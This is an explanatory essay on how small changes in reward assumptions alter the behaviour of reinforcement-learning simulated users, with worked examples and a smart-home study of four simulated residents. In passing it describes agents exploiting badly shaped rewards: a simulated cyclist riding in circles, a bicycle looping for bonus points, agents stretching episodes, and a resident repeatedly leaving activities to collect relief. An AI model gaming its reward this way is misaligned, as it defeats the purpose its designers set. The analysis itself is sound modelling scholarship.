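# How small changes in assumed rewards alter simulated human behaviour, and what that means for predicting how users respond to AI systems

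## Simulated people and the rewards they are given

A simulated user is a program that stands in for a person while engineers design, train or test a system that people will use. They use these programs because real people are slow and expensive to study and don't repeat their behaviour exactly, whereas a program can run the same scenario a million times. *User Simulation in the Era of Generative AI* (Balog and Zhai, 2025) describes the aim as an agent that can reproduce every action a particular user may take while attempting a particular task on a particular system. Some simulated users only click or ignore a search result, while others hold long conversations or run a household.

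Modellers often express what a simulated person wants as numerical rewards and let a learning algorithm find the behaviour that earns the most, instead of scripting that behaviour. Suman, Etemad and Rivest (2021), in *Potential Impacts of Smart Homes on Human Behavior*, built simulated residents this way to find out whether a smart home that sets temperature and humidity could change what its occupants do. Studies like theirs raise the question of how much of the predicted behaviour comes from the system and how much from the rewards the modeller chose.

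### A person as a learner

A person at home has half an hour free before dinner and chooses every ten minutes between resting and exercising. Modellers usually describe this kind of task as a Markov decision process, which lists the situations the person can be in, the actions open in each, and what follows from each action. Each situation, called a state, must include everything that bears on the next choice. In this example, the state is the number of ten-minute blocks remaining and how much of a workout she has already done.

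The reward function assigns a number to each action in each situation to represent what the person wants. Suppose a ten-minute block of rest is worth 1, and a workout takes all three blocks. Each block of exercise is worth −1 for the effort, except the one that completes the workout, which is worth 6 because finishing feels good. In the textbook chapter *Rationality* by Hornbæk, Kristensson and Oulasvirta (2025), costs are negative rewards, and rewards are mostly things like enjoyment, productivity or appreciation from others, seldom money.

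The 1, the −1 and the 6 are reward assumptions, meaning a modeller's choices about the terms of the reward function, their weights or their form. None of them was measured. Published models can be almost as simple. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning as a Model of Human Task Interleaving* (Gebhardt, Oulasvirta and Hilliges, 2020) simulates people who divide their time among tasks such as reading and typing. They receive a reward for continuing a task and a penalty for leaving it, and both depend on how far along the task is.

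Rewards that come later usually count for less. For each step a reward lies in the future, the modeller multiplies it by the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.9, the reward of 6 for finishing is worth 0.9 × 0.9 × 6 = 4.86 when she decides whether to start. With γ at 0, only the next ten minutes count, so she never leaves the sofa. Gebhardt and colleagues interpret a low γ psychologically as describing someone who switches to whatever is rewarding now, and a high γ as describing someone who holds out for a larger reward later.

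The action value, written Q, is the total discounted reward to expect from taking an action now and acting well afterwards. At the start of the half hour:

$$Q(\text{exercise}) = -1 + 0.9(-1) + 0.81(6) = 2.96$$

$$Q(\text{rest}) = 1 + 0.9(1) + 0.81(1) = 2.71$$

The Q for exercise is 0.25 higher than the Q for the next best action. This difference is called the action gap. A policy is an agent's rule for picking an action in each situation, and the simplest policy picks the action with the highest Q. A policy also covers situations she may never reach. For instance, if she has rested for the first ten minutes, the best policy is to keep resting, because she no longer has time to finish a workout.

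With three blocks and two actions, arithmetic is enough. Realistic models have far too many situations for that, so the program estimates Q from experience. A common method is Q-learning, which adjusts one estimate after every action:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right]$$

Here s is the situation, a the action, r the reward just received and s′ the situation that follows. The learning rate α sets how far one experience moves the estimate. Suppose every estimate starts at 0, α is 0.5, and the simulated person works out on the first evening. The estimates for the first two blocks of exercise fall to −0.5, and the estimate for the last block rises to 3. After a second workout, the estimate for the middle block rises to 0.6 because the estimate for the last block is now positive, while the estimate for the first block falls to −0.75. The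 reward for finishing doesn't begin to raise the estimate for the first block, and so for the decision to get off the sofa, until the third evening.

A learner that always took the action with the highest estimate would have given up after the first evening, so modellers make the program choose at random some of the time, and less often as training goes on. *Inferring Cognitive Models from Data using Approximate Bayesian Computation* (Kangasrääsiö, Athukorala and colleagues, 2016) describes a simulated user that trains for 20 million episodes to find items in an eight-item menu. No person learned menus that way, but the trial and error is a method for computing good behaviour and need not resemble how people learned it.

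*Computational Rationality as a Theory of Interaction* (Oulasvirta, Jokinen and Howes, 2022) centres on the assumption that users do what is best for them, within the limits of their minds and their experience. This assumption justifies using behaviour that earns high reward to predict what people do. It allows for forgetting and wrong beliefs. But "best" still means whatever the reward function scores highly, so a mistake in that function carries over into the prediction.

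### Noisy choice

Real people waver, and a gap of 0.25 looks like the sort of thing they would waver over. The usual remedy is to assume noisy choice: people pick better actions more often, but not always. As a formula,

$$p(a \mid s) \propto \exp(\beta\, Q(s,a))$$

The probability of each action is exp(βQ), where Q is the action's value, divided by the sum of exp(βQ) over all available actions. The parameter β sets how reliably the person picks the better action. The person at home exercises 50% of the time when β is 0, 56% when β is 1 and 92% when β is 10. As β grows without limit, the probability that she exercises approaches 100%.

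Only differences between action values matter in this formula, so adding 100 to both values leaves the probabilities unchanged. The scale of the rewards can't be separated from β, because multiplying every reward by 10 and dividing β by 10 also leaves the probabilities unchanged. *Reinforcement Learning Measurement Model* (Xu and Ji, 2026) uses β as a measure of a person's ability, so it has to fix the scale of the action values before comparing people. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) fixes the unit of utility for the same reason. A reported β of 5 can't be interpreted without knowing the units. Doubling all the rewards while keeping β fixed makes the simulated person more decisive without changing her priorities.

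A modeller must also decide whether "acting well afterwards" means acting perfectly or as noisily as now. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* computes action values as if later choices were the best ones. An older model that Xu and Ji build on lets the later choices be noisy too. For the half hour at home, with the same rewards and β at 1, the noisy version widens the gap from 0.25 to about 0.48, mostly because a person who rests first may then waste effort on a workout she has no time to finish.

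One of the formula's known defects, as *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) points out, is that it obeys the "independence of irrelevant alternatives", meaning that the odds between two options do not depend on what else is on offer. If she is evenly split between the sofa and a workout video, adding a second, nearly identical video lowers her predicted probability of choosing the sofa from a half to a third, which is hard to believe of anyone.

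A deeper criticism is that human errors follow patterns. In *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions* (the title uses the physicists' name for the formula), Lindner and El-Assady (2022) argue that models of people have to be personal, contextual and able to change over time. Someone who always skips exercise after a bad day at work is not choosing at random, so a model that treats her choices as noise is misspecified, meaning that its assumptions about the person are wrong, in form or in numbers. Lindner and El-Assady acknowledge that researchers keep the simple formula largely because it makes the learning problem tractable.

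### Three kinds of simulated user

The learner described so far maximises a reward that the modeller wrote. It is well suited to design, before there is a product to try. Hornbæk and colleagues suggest using a computer to search for the best interface layout, and checking how well a design works when users' interests or abilities differ from those assumed. Developers can also train a system against such a learner, as Suman and colleagues do with a smart home and an already trained simulated resident. The learner is useful because it can respond to a house or menu that no human has yet seen, but its rewards are not those of any particular person.

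Other modellers start from records of human behaviour and use them to estimate some of the model's parameters. Kangasrääsiö and colleagues had only the times at which people clicked on menu items, so they ran the simulated user with many parameter values and looked for those that produced similar click times. They estimated parameters such as how long the eyes rest on an item and how likely the user is to remember the menu, but they chose the large reward for picking the right item themselves. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2025), in *More Than Irrational*, likewise estimate how quickly a user forgets, so that an assistant can decide whether to give a reminder or outright advice.

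Reward inference, also known as inverse reinforcement learning, means working out the reward function from a person's behaviour. Balog and Zhai's *User Simulation for Evaluating Information Access Systems* (2023) contrasts it with ordinary reinforcement learning, where the modeller must define the reward, which is often difficult. Models fitted to data are used to adapt a system to individuals and to generate training data for it. Balog and Zhai also count the reward models behind today's chatbots as simulated users, because these models learn from human preferences and then stand in for human judgement during training.

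The newest simulated users are language models that a developer instructs to play a person. *τ-bench* (2024), a test for AI agents that use tools on a customer's behalf, gives a language model a written scenario and has it talk to the agent as the customer would. *UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026) describes a version in which the model receives a private brief with a persona, a goal, instructions for the task, and a list of what the customer knows and does not know. A language model playing the person at home might read that she is tired, has half an hour and has promised herself to exercise more. The brief contains no numerical rewards such as 6 or −1. Its wording and the model's training still carry assumptions about what she wants, but these are not stored as numbers that a developer could change by 5%.

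Developers use these role-players mainly to assess a system before release. OpenAI, for example, lists mental-health tests with adversarial simulated users in the safety documentation for GPT-5.6. Jain and Sandhu note that simulated users are now starting to be used in training as well.

How accurate a simulated user needs to be depends on its purpose. Balog and Zhai argue that an imperfect one can still be useful. That seems right for comparing two designs, because errors that affect both equally will often leave their ranking unchanged. Forecasting that people will stop exercising once they own a certain device requires much more accuracy, because the simulated behaviour itself has to be right.

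### What counts as a small change in reward

A reward function is often a weighted sum of components. *What Makes a Model Breathe?* (2025), a paper on simulated bodies that operate computers, lists closeness to the target, effort, and a bonus for completing the task as typical components. "A small change in the reward" can therefore mean several things, which are easy to confuse.

A small change in an assumed reward may be numerical, as when the modeller lowers the reward for finishing a workout from 6 to 5.7. The simulated person still cares about the same things, but in slightly different proportions.

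A small change in an assumed reward may mean adding one term. For example, a modeller might subtract 0.1 from a simulated person's reward for every degree by which the room departs from a comfortable temperature. The coefficient is tiny, but it allows a thermostat to affect the person's choices for the first time. A modeller who tests the original model by varying every weight by 10% will never find this effect, because the term's weight was zero and 10% of zero is zero.

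A small change can also mean one that is small relative to the total reward, and this is where intuition is least reliable. Cutting the reward for finishing by 0.3 lowers the value of starting to exercise by 0.243 after discounting, about 8% of 2.96. Adding 10 to the reward for every action in every block raises both action values by 27.1 and leaves her behaviour exactly the same, because the half hour has three blocks whatever she does. (If she could end it early, a bonus for every block would give her a reason to continue.) The value of exercising is then 30.06, and the same cut is 0.8% of it. The action gap is still 0.25, so the cut is 97% of the gap in both versions.

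## Why a small change in reward can change the whole behaviour

The simulated person at home would give up her workout if the reward for finishing it fell by slightly more than 0.3. Much smaller changes in reward can alter choices with longer-lasting consequences, as an example with only two activities shows.

### Two activities and a threshold

Suppose a simulated person reads every evening and would get a reward of 1 per evening for ever. She could switch to drawing, which subtracts c = 0.5 from her reward once, for the effort of getting started, and gives her 1 + δ per evening, starting the same evening. Here δ is a reward assumption, the extra enjoyment the modeller thinks she gets from an evening of drawing compared with an evening of reading.

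A reward of 1 every evening adds up to 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ) after discounting. The two options are therefore worth

$$Q(\text{stay}) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}, \qquad Q(\text{move}) = -c + \frac{1+\delta}{1-\gamma}$$

Moving is better when δ/(1 − γ) > c, or equivalently when δ > c(1 − γ). The best action therefore changes at the threshold δ = c(1 − γ).

| Discount factor γ | Value of reading for ever | Threshold for δ when c = 0.5 |
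|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.25 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 0.025 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.005 |

At γ = 0.5, drawing has to be 25% better than reading before she moves, but at γ = 0.99, half a percent is enough. Probably no one could measure a person's enjoyment of an evening that precisely. Her behaviour also changes abruptly. With γ at 0.95, she reads every evening if δ is 0.024 and draws every evening if δ is 0.026.

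The threshold shrinks because she takes the 0.5 penalty for changing over once but collects the extra enjoyment every evening, and the further ahead she looks, the more evenings count. A change to a one-off reward counts only once. With γ at 0.99 and δ at 0.004, the extra enjoyment is worth 0.4 in total, so the penalty would have to fall from 0.5 to below 0.4, a cut of more than a fifth, before she changed over. Modellers should therefore worry most about errors in recurring rewards.

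The discount factor is also an assumption, and changing it alone can reverse the choice. If δ is 0.01, the threshold is γ = 0.98, so she reads at 0.97 and draws at 0.99. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) calls this an "optimal policy shift". One of its constructions reduces to the equation 0.1/(1 − γ) = γ, which holds when 0.1 at every step is worth as much as a single reward of 1 one step from now. Its solutions are about 0.11 and 0.89. Given those two options, a very short-sighted person would take the steady 0.1, a moderately patient person would take the single reward, and a very patient person would take the steady 0.1 again.

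### From rewards to action values to choices

Xu (2025), in *The Policy Cliff*, gives a general account of these reversals. Xu wants to explain why language models trained by reinforcement learning sometimes change their behaviour abruptly, but the theorems cover Markov decision processes in general, including ones that describe simulated people. Xu first traces how a change in reward affects action values, then how the change in action values affects choices.

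The first stage is well behaved. Let ε be the largest change in any single reward, and D the largest change in any action value that results. An action's value is its immediate reward plus γ times the value of the best continuation. The immediate reward changes by at most ε. The value of the best continuation changes by at most D, because the maximum of several numbers can't move further than whichever of them moves most. So

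$$D \le \varepsilon + \gamma D, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad D \le \frac{\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

With γ at 0.95, action values move by at most 20 times the change in reward. That may be a lot, but the bound is proportional to the change in reward. *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets* (2026) uses the same argument to show that the action values of an agent with several weighted goals vary continuously with the weights.

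A small change in reward can have a large effect in the second stage, when the agent picks the action with the highest value. Xu shows that a tiny change can't make an action best if it was far from best before, but it can rule out an action that was tied for best.

Xu proves that the policy is continuous in the reward if every situation has a single best action, and still has one under all reward functions close enough to the assumed one. Small changes in reward then produce only small changes in behaviour. If a person has only a few possible actions, such as reading and drawing, a small enough change in reward doesn't change their behaviour at all, because there is no action in between.

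When two actions are tied for the highest value, a tiny change in reward can change the policy abruptly. Xu's proof starts from the tied action values, raises one of them slightly, and works backwards to find rewards that would produce the new values. If the action value rises by 0.001, no reward has to change by more than (1 + γ) × 0.001. The same method works for any increase, however small, so an arbitrarily small change in reward can break the tie. A simulated person who split her choices evenly between the two actions then chooses one of them every time. In the two-activity example with γ at 0.95, the tie is at δ = 0.025, and any increase in δ breaks it.

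The total reward she can expect stays at 20 until δ reaches 0.025 and then rises steadily, with no jump. At δ = 0.03, moving is worth 20.1 and staying is worth 20, so a person who wrongly kept reading would lose about half a percent. That difference hardly matters to her, but it is important to a designer who wants to know whether people will read or draw. A model can predict the total reward almost exactly and still be completely wrong about the behaviour. Xu draws a similar contrast between Go, where moves are only a means to winning, and language models, whose output is the product itself. Predicting what people do is like the second case, because their behaviour is what we want to get right.

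It is harder to say how often a modeller will land near a tie. Ingebrand, Zhang and Topcu (2024), in *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning via Function Encoders*, expect the best policy to change smoothly or not at all over most of the range of possible rewards, with a few isolated jumps. In their example, an agent on a grid receives a reward of c times its horizontal position. It should go right whenever c is positive and left whenever c is negative, so a small change in c alters the best policy only when c is near zero. They acknowledge that one could contrive a task that breaks this pattern, but say they don't see such tasks in practice.

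Xu expects ties to be common in language models because many wordings of an answer are equally good. Simulated people may be prone to ties for a different reason. Modellers like round numbers and leave out most of what distinguishes one activity from another, so activities can easily end up with equal rewards. Suppose there is no penalty for switching and both activities have a reward of 1. Adding 0.001 per evening to one of them for a more comfortable chair would then decide how she spends every evening. Xu calls this the tie-breaker effect and notes that developers can use it deliberately, for instance by adding a small bonus for a preferred answer format.

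These results concern the best policy for a given reward function. Simulated behaviour can also change abruptly because the program failed to learn that policy (see "Simulated arms pressing buttons").

### How much change is safe

The bound on action values also yields a safe margin, a size of change that cannot reverse a choice. If no reward changes by more than ε, the value of the best action falls by at most ε/(1 − γ), and the value of the next best rises by at most the same amount. The action gap between them therefore shrinks by at most 2ε/(1 − γ). The choice stands as long as

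$$\varepsilon < \frac{(\text{action gap})(1-\gamma)}{2}$$

In the two-activity example with δ at 0 and γ at 0.95, staying is worth 20 and moving is worth 19.5. The gap is 0.5, so the safe margin is 0.5 × 0.05 / 2 = 0.0125. That is half the threshold of 0.025, because the threshold applies when only the payoff of drawing changes. If the payoff of reading falls to 0.9875 and that of drawing rises to 1.0125, both options are worth exactly 19.75. Any larger change of this kind reverses the choice, so the margin is exact here.

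To guarantee that a reward change leaves the whole policy the same, the margin must be based on the smallest action gap in any situation the person might face. If the model has finitely many situations and actions, and one best action in each situation, that gap is above zero, so a margin exists, though it may be tiny.

The margin can also be much smaller than necessary for a particular change. The half hour at home has only three blocks, so 1/(1 − γ) is replaced by 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71, and the action gap of 0.25 gives a margin of about 0.046. Yet the reward for finishing the workout can fall by 0.3 without changing what she does. The margin is smaller because it covers the worst case, in which every block of exercise becomes less rewarding and every block of rest more so. Changes within the margin cannot alter behaviour, so only larger ones need checking.

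### Noisy choice turns the cliff into a slope

Real people presumably don't all give up reading for ever at δ = 0.025. Noisy choice softens the jump. Treat the decision as a single choice between two commitments, reading for ever or drawing for ever. The probability of staying is then

$$p(\text{stay}) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\left[\beta\left(\dfrac{\delta}{1-\gamma}-c\right)\right]}$$

With γ at 0.95 and c at 0.5, this gives:

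| δ | Probability of staying, β = 1 | Probability of staying, β = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | 0.993 |
| 0.025 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.05 | 0.38 | 0.007 |

Noise changes only how steeply behaviour shifts around the threshold, not where the threshold is. At β = 1, raising δ from 0 to 0.05 lowers the probability of staying by 24 percentage points. At β = 10, the same change reverses the behaviour almost completely.

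Xu reaches a similar result by way of entropy regularisation, a training method that pays an agent a bonus for keeping its choices varied. Entropy measures how evenly an agent spreads its probability over the available actions, and a weight α sets the size of the bonus. The best policy under this scheme takes the form of noisy choice, with 1/α in the role of β and later choices noisy as well. If no reward changes by more than ε, Xu proves that the probability of any action shifts by at most

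$$\frac{\varepsilon}{2\alpha(1-\gamma)}$$

So the policy is continuous again, even at ties, but it can still change sharply with small changes in the rewards. With γ = 0.95 and α = 1, a change of 0.01 in the rewards can shift a probability by at most 10 percentage points. Lowering α to 0.1 (β = 10) raises that limit to 100 points, which is the most any probability can change.

Xu also points out that the agent gives up some reward by sometimes choosing worse actions. When δ is 0 and β is 1, the simulated reader moves 38% of the time and loses 0.5 each time, an average loss of about 0.19. This loss is a real drawback for an AI system in use, but it may be realistic for a simulated person, provided the modeller has good grounds for the value of β. A low β makes a prediction less sensitive to the reward function partly because it makes the prediction less definite.

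It also matters how often the person gets to choose. Suppose she decides afresh each evening, with β at 1 and δ at 0, and never goes back to reading once she has left. If she has a 38% chance of leaving each evening, the chance she is still reading after five evenings is only about 9%, even though reading is the better option. With δ at 0.05, the effect runs the other way. Moving tonight is worth 20.5, and reading tonight before moving tomorrow is worth 20.475, so waiting an evening lowers the value by only 0.025. At β = 10, she would then stay for the evening with a probability of 0.44, compared with 0.007 when she had to commit for ever. The rewards and β are the same whether she chooses once or every evening, so a modeller who reports only those leaves out how often she chooses, which also determines the prediction.

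### Large rewards that change nothing

A change of 0.026 per evening can be enough to reverse the reader's choice, yet a bonus of 95 can leave it alone. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, studied the extra rewards that engineers add to help a program learn faster, a practice known as reward shaping. They identified a kind of addition that never changes the best policy. The engineer assigns each situation s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds to the reward for going from s to s′ the amount

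$$F = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

This is potential-based shaping. Suppose reading has a potential of 0, drawing has a potential of 100, and the discount factor γ is 0.95. Switching from reading to drawing then earns an extra 0.95 × 100 − 0 = 95, and every later evening of drawing earns an extra 0.95 × 100 − 100 = −5. After discounting, those later losses add up to −95, which exactly cancels the bonus, so switching to drawing and continuing to read are each worth the same as before.

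The same cancellation happens along any path, because each step subtracts the potential that the previous step added. Shaping therefore changes the value of every action in situation s by the same amount, −Φ(s), so the action gap doesn't change. Noisy choice depends only on differences between action values, so shaping doesn't affect it either.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) showed in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that only two kinds of change in reward, alone or combined, leave noisy choice the same when β is fixed. One is potential-based shaping. The other moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action while keeping the action's average reward the same. Multiplying all rewards by a positive number other than 1 does change noisy choice, because it makes a noisy person more or less decisive.

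A bonus for progress is much riskier if it is not taken back when the progress is undone. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides on the work of Ng and colleagues, gives the example of a bicycle that loses 1 point for every move and gains 100 for reaching a goal. To help it learn, a designer adds 3 points for each move in the right direction. A move forward now gains 2 points and a move back still loses 1, so each round trip gains 1. Without discounting, the bicycle gets more reward by going back and forth for ever than by reaching the goal. Potential-based shaping would also subtract 3 points for each move back, so each round trip would lose 2, as it did before the bonus was added.

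Klassen cites a 1998 experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but didn't penalise it for riding away. The cyclist rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around the starting point.

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. As Bahrpeyma (2026) explains in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, it means that no other form of added reward is safe in every possible environment. Another form may still be harmless in a particular environment. For example, adding 0.01 per evening to the value of drawing is not potential-based, but it does not change what the reader does because 0.01 is below the threshold.

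### When adding a constant matters

Modellers often treat the zero point of a reward scale as arbitrary. Whether it is depends on whether the person can end the activity.

If a task never ends, adding a constant b to every reward adds b/(1 − γ) to every action value, where γ is the discount factor (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2022, *Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping*). The differences between action values stay the same, so the best policy does too. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) classes the constant as a special case of potential-based shaping, in which every situation has the same potential. Adding a constant also leaves the best policy unchanged when the task has a fixed length, like the half hour before dinner.

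Adding a constant to the reward can change behaviour when actions affect how long the rewards continue. Suppose each minute in an app is worth −0.1 to a simulated user, and closing the app ends the simulation with no further reward. She closes it at once. If 0.2 is added to the reward for each minute, staying is worth 0.1 per minute, or 2 in total with a discount factor γ of 0.95, so she never leaves. If she also received 0.2 for every minute after closing, she would leave at once again, because she would get the constant whatever she did.

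*DERAIL* (2020), a set of small diagnostic tasks for learning algorithms, includes a simple example of this problem. An agent can alternate between two situations until time runs out, or move to a third that ends the task early. If every reward is +1, the agent should keep going as long as possible. Subtracting 2 from every reward makes each one −1, and the agent should then end the task immediately.

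The same effect appears in larger tasks. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) tested agents that learn by imitating demonstrations. Agents that received only positive rewards let every episode run to its time limit and failed to learn any of the tasks. Agents that received only negative rewards did well when completing the task was the only way to end an episode. When there were other ways to end it, they finished sooner but succeeded less often than agents with neutral rewards, because some ended the episode without completing the task.

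Potential-based shaping needs an extra condition for the same reason. Suppose the reader could take up drawing, collect the bonus of 95 and then give up both activities for good. She would escape the later losses meant to cancel the bonus. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) warns that shaping can change the best policy when a task ends in a situation with an arbitrary potential. The usual remedy is to give every ending a potential of 0. Quitting drawing then brings a penalty of 100 one evening later, which is worth 95 after discounting and so cancels the bonus.

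Adding or subtracting a constant from every reward can affect whether an agent finds the best policy, even when it doesn't change which policy is best. Sun and colleagues trained an agent to cross a maze with a reward only at the far corner, and it learned much faster when they subtracted a constant from every reward. Its estimates of each action's value started near zero, so any action it had tried soon looked worse than those it hadn't, which led it to explore. Adding a constant instead makes an agent stick to actions it has already tried.

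*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025) reports an even sharper difference for an agent that learns to adjust the settings of a search algorithm. Subtracting 1, 3 or 5 from every reward worked better than adding the same amounts, and the agents with positive constants failed completely on problems above size 50. Poor exploration may be only part of the explanation. A search like this normally stops when it finds the answer, so a positive constant may also have rewarded the agent for taking longer.

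## A smart home and four simulated residents

It is easy to invent a simulated person whose behaviour reverses at a threshold, such as the reader with the drawing habit, but Suman and colleagues came across a reversal in their smart-home simulation without setting out to build one. They posted the study as a preprint in February 2021, revised it that June, and published it in a journal in 2022. The home worked well for two of the four simulated residents. The other two, whose rewards differed slightly, began to drop one activity for another.

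### The resident and the home

The simulated resident has three activities: rest, leisure and workout. At each step she can continue the current activity, leave it, or adjust the temperature and humidity. Suman and colleagues built her on the task-switching model of Gebhardt and colleagues. She learns on more than one level, both which activity to take up and how long to stay with it. Her problem is a semi-Markov decision process, meaning a Markov decision process in which one choice, such as starting a workout, can take a varying number of steps.

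The home uses Q-learning. Its inputs are the temperature, the humidity and the current activity, and it receives a penalty whenever the resident adjusts the controls. It therefore does best by setting the room the way she likes it before she does so. Suman and colleagues trained the home on a generic resident and then tested it on others.

Penalising adjustments is a reasonable way to train a thermostat, since an adjustment is a fairly clear sign that the setting was wrong. But a resident who abandons her workout because the room is too hot has made no adjustment, so the home receives no penalty. A designer who tracked only the home's penalty could miss the kind of behaviour that Suman and colleagues were looking for.

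The resident and the home each learn in an environment that the other keeps changing. If the home warms the room during a workout, the resident may learn that workouts are unpleasant, and the home then learns from what she does next.

### One extra term

Residents A and B have a plain reward function. A step of an activity is worth r, any discomfort from the temperature and humidity subtracts d, and leaving an activity costs c. Residents C and D have the same function with one addition, which gives them d when they leave:

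$$\text{A and B:}\quad R(\text{continue}) = r - d, \qquad R(\text{leave}) = -c$$

$$\text{C and D:}\quad R(\text{continue}) = r - d, \qquad R(\text{leave}) = -c + d$$

The added term d represents relief, the pleasure of getting away from something uncomfortable. It increases with the discomfort.

The immediate advantage of continuing is the reward for continuing minus the reward for leaving, which is r + c − d for A and B and r + c − 2d for C and D. If the residents considered only the next step, A and B would put up with discomfort until it reached r + c, while C and D would leave at half that level.

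For example, suppose r = 1, c = 0.5 and d = 0.9. Continuing is then worth 0.1 to all four residents. Leaving is worth −0.5 to A and B, so they stay, but 0.4 to C and D, so they leave.

The relief term has such a strong effect because it counts the same discomfort twice. The plain function already gives a resident a reason to leave an uncomfortable activity, because leaving stops her losing d at every step. The relief term adds a reward of d when she leaves. People may well enjoy relief beyond the absence of discomfort, so the term isn't absurd. But in the choice between staying and leaving, it has the same immediate effect as doubling the weight on discomfort.

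So the change adds only one symbol to one line, but its effect is arguably not small. Suppose the reward for leaving included a term kd, with k anywhere from 0 (the plain function) to 1 (the full relief term). Leaving would then become attractive once discomfort exceeded (r + c)/(1 + k). With r + c at 1.5, a k of 0.1 lowers that threshold from 1.5 to about 1.36, which would matter only to a resident who was already close to leaving. With d at 0.9, k has to exceed two thirds before the choice reverses, and C and D have a k of 1.

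All of this ignores future reward. Including it, the difference in action value is

$$Q(\text{continue}) - Q(\text{leave}) = r + c - 2d + \gamma\,[V(\text{after continuing}) - V(\text{after leaving})]$$

where V is the value of the situation she ends up in, assuming that she acts well from then on. If she has nearly finished a workout and finishing brings a large reward, the bracket is positive and she may stay through a lot of discomfort. If the next activity suits the current temperature better, the bracket is negative and she may leave sooner. The one-step comparison is exact only when both choices lead to equally good futures, for example when every activity is equally rewarding and equally uncomfortable, and none of them ever ends.

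The relief term also has a defect that only shows up over several steps. It rewards the resident for leaving discomfort but doesn't penalize her for entering more of it. If the next activity is just as uncomfortable, she can leave that one too and collect d again. With the invented numbers, a resident who leaves at every step earns 0.4 each time and never does any of the activities. The bicycle that gained points for moving forward and did not lose them for moving back had the same defect. Potential-based shaping would avoid it. With a potential of −d, a resident who went from discomfort d to discomfort d′ would receive d − γd′, so she would gain almost nothing by moving between two equally uncomfortable activities. If this version of relief applied to every action, including continuing and adjusting, it would not change her best policy.

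### With and without the home

Without the smart home, all four residents set the temperature and humidity to suit themselves and complete their activities. The table shows what Suman and colleagues recorded for each resident, first alone and then with the smart home.

| Resident | Relief term | Steps spent adjusting, alone | Steps spent adjusting, with the home | Mean reward, alone | Mean reward, with the home |
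|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | No | 21 | 11 | 253 | 260 |
| B | No | 13 | 8 | 255 | 256 |
| C | Yes | 26 | 36 | 264 | 197 |
| D | Yes | 22 | 26 | 255 | 201 |

The smart home works as intended for A and B. A spends about half as many steps on the controls as before, and B about 40% fewer. This seems to raise A's reward by less than 3% and B's by almost nothing, which suggests that adjusting the room was never much of a burden for them.

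The number of adjusting steps rises by more than a third for C and by about a fifth for D. The home has made things worse by the measure it learned from. Mean reward falls by about 25% for C and 21% for D. These losses are far larger than the gains for A and B, so a designer who averaged over all four residents would conclude that the home does harm. Simulating only A and B would have led the designer to conclude that it helps a little.

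A resident switches away from an activity when the estimated value she has learned for leaving is higher than the one for continuing. With the home present, C and D reach that point before their activities are complete. This is consistent with their lower rewards, because leaving can be a resident's best available action even if all her options are worse than before the home came.

The figures for D need some caution because the preprint's text about D contradicts its table of results. Comparing rewards between residents is also risky because only C and D can earn reward from relief, so a mean of 255 isn't equivalent for B and D. The change in each resident's own reward is safer to interpret.

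### Why the difference stays hidden

Before the smart home arrives, someone watching the four residents would have little reason to single out resident D. She spends 22 steps adjusting the room, compared with 21 for A, and her mean reward is the same as B's.

This happens because the two reward functions differ only when a resident is uncomfortable. When a resident is comfortable, d is 0 and the relief term adds nothing, so continuing is worth r and leaving is worth −c to all four. A resident who controls her own thermostat can make herself comfortable within a few steps, so she spends most of her time in situations where the two functions are identical, unless something keeps the room uncomfortable.

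A deliberately crude home makes the mechanism visible. Keep r at 1, c at 0.5, d at 0.9 and γ at 0.95, and suppose that an activity never ends, that every activity is equally uncomfortable until she adjusts the room, and that adjusting takes one step, earns nothing and removes all discomfort. If the room then stays as she set it, her main options are worth the following:

| What she does | Value without the relief term | Value with the relief term |
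|---|---|---|
| Adjust once, then continue | 19 | 19 |
| Continue in discomfort | 2 | 2 |
| Leave at every step | −10 | 8 |

Both residents adjust the room once and carry on. Their behaviour is the same, and so is the reward they collect.

If the home instead restores its own setting right after every adjustment, adjusting is useless and the option worth 19 disappears. The resident without the relief term continues in discomfort, for a total of 2, while the resident with it leaves at every step, for a total of 8. The two residents were impossible to tell apart before and now do opposite things, although what each of them wants hasn't changed.

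The home in the study had a penalty to avoid, so it didn't undo every adjustment. But it can still have some of the same effect by keeping the room slightly wrong often enough that d is above 0 for a good part of an activity.

The form of the extra term matters here as well as its size. Suppose a modeller doubled the weight on discomfort in the plain function, so that the reward was r − 2d for continuing and −c for leaving. The immediate advantage of continuing would be r + c − 2d, the same as with the relief term. In the stubborn home, however, the reward per step would now be −0.8 for continuing, −0.5 for leaving and 0 for adjusting, so the resident would keep adjusting the thermostat and never start an activity. With the relief term she moves frequently between activities, so a designer would draw different lessons from the two models.

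*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves a general and more extreme version of this. It considers any two environments that share the same situations and actions but differ in what some of those actions lead to. For any reward function, there is another that no one could tell apart from it in the first environment, but that can take any values in the second for the actions whose consequences have changed.

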